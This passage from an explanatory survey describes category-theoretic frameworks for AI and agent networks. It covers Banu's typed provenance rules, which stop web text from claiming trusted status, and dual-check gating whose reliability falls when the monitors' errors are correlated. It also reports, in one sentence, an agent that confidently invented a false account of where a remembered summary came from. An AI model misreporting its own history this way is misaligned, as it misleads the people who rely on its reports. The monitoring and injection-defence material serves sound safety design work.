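The position paper had a faster effect on investors. Gavranović and Lessard write in *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists* (2024) that their company, Symbolica, did not start out with category theory. According to Baez, the founder, George Morgan, had $2 million from the investor Vinod Khosla and a different mathematical approach. Khosla liked the direction of the position paper and invested $30 million more, and Morgan hired category theorists, including Ghani. But Morgan still preferred his original approach, and after continued disagreements he fired some of them.

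In December 2025, several of the paper's authors were still talking about the programme's promise. The description of their interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Making deep learning perform real algorithms with Category Theory* (2025), says that category theory could provide a "Periodic Table" for neural networks. It also says that language models can't reliably add large numbers, but this argument has weakened as ordinary models have become much better at mathematics.

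### Frameworks for AI agents

More recent work applies these methods to the connections between language-model agents rather than the networks inside them. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, describes each agent's capabilities with polynomial interfaces like Spivak's. Typing rules then forbid some faulty connections before the system runs. They also label where information came from, so that text on a web page can't gain trusted status merely because it contains a claim to be trustworthy.

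One of Banu's designs, borrowed from gene networks, lets an action proceed only if two checks approve it. Suppose each check wrongly approves 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both approve only 1%. But two checks built on the same language model may make the same mistakes, and if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both approve 5.5%. Banu's bounds on errors allow for such correlation. The design also blocks more harmless actions than a single check would. If two independent checks each wrongly reject 5% of harmless actions, together they would reject almost 10%.

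Banu's software comes with 1,813 tests and 116 examples. These support the claim that such a system can be built, but not that it makes agents safer. Banu also proves four theorems about groups of agents, including one on how errors grow, and finds their qualitative predictions consistent with published benchmarks. A rule for stopping runs that are going badly rests on another team's experiment, in which failed runs on planning tasks averaged 9.4 routing decisions and successful ones 7.3. That difference is useful evidence for the rule, but it does not depend on category theory.

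de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026), in *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, want to compare whole designs for agents. They separate the order of an agent's operations from the way it organises knowledge. A doctor, for instance, may keep observing, deciding, acting and evaluating in the same order while learning that one disease is really two. A third layer states the conditions that any working version of the design must satisfy.

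De los Riscos and colleagues present case studies of reinforcement learning, two designs that add causal models or reusable schemas, and AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Their framework could show that two designs differ only in their knowledge layer, but the researchers leave empirical evaluation for later. Banu has already adopted their definition of an architecture.

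William Waites of the University of Southampton has developed a smaller language for connecting language models so that they check one another. Baez (2026), announcing it in *category theory for agent networks*, says the aim is more robust results but gives no measurements. In a follow-up, Waites covers *session types*, which specify the order in which programs may exchange messages. He also describes an agent that confidently invented a false explanation of where a summary in its memory had come from. A session type could require the agent to receive the correct history before answering, but couldn't ensure that it reported the history truthfully.

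### Who uses this in alignment research?

The users of these tools are mostly blockchain developers, some epidemiologists and the tools' own authors. Within AI safety, Safeguarded AI accounts for most of the use. Cartesian frames are an exception, because Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, developed them to give a better account of agents. Other alignment researchers borrow the diagrams and the vocabulary of composition but few of the theorems, and there is little sign that teams who test or train leading AI models rely on any of these.

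Agent foundations faces a similar complaint about its mathematics. In *Agent foundations*, Altair says it is hard to see how experiments would help, because the powerful agents in question don't exist yet and the field lacks understanding rather than data. Altair compares the work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which preceded modern computers. A critic replied that most elegant mathematics never finds a practical use, and that people remember the exceptions. The critic added that a sound theory of agency should already be informative about humans and current AI models.

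Compositional theories can meet this demand more easily than most, since they make claims about how parts combine. A researcher could measure the error rates of two language-model agents separately, use a composition rule to predict the error rate of the pair, and then run them together. If the rule's predictions held for new pairs and beat a simple estimate that ignores how the agents are connected, safety teams would have a reason to use the rule even if they had no interest in category theory.
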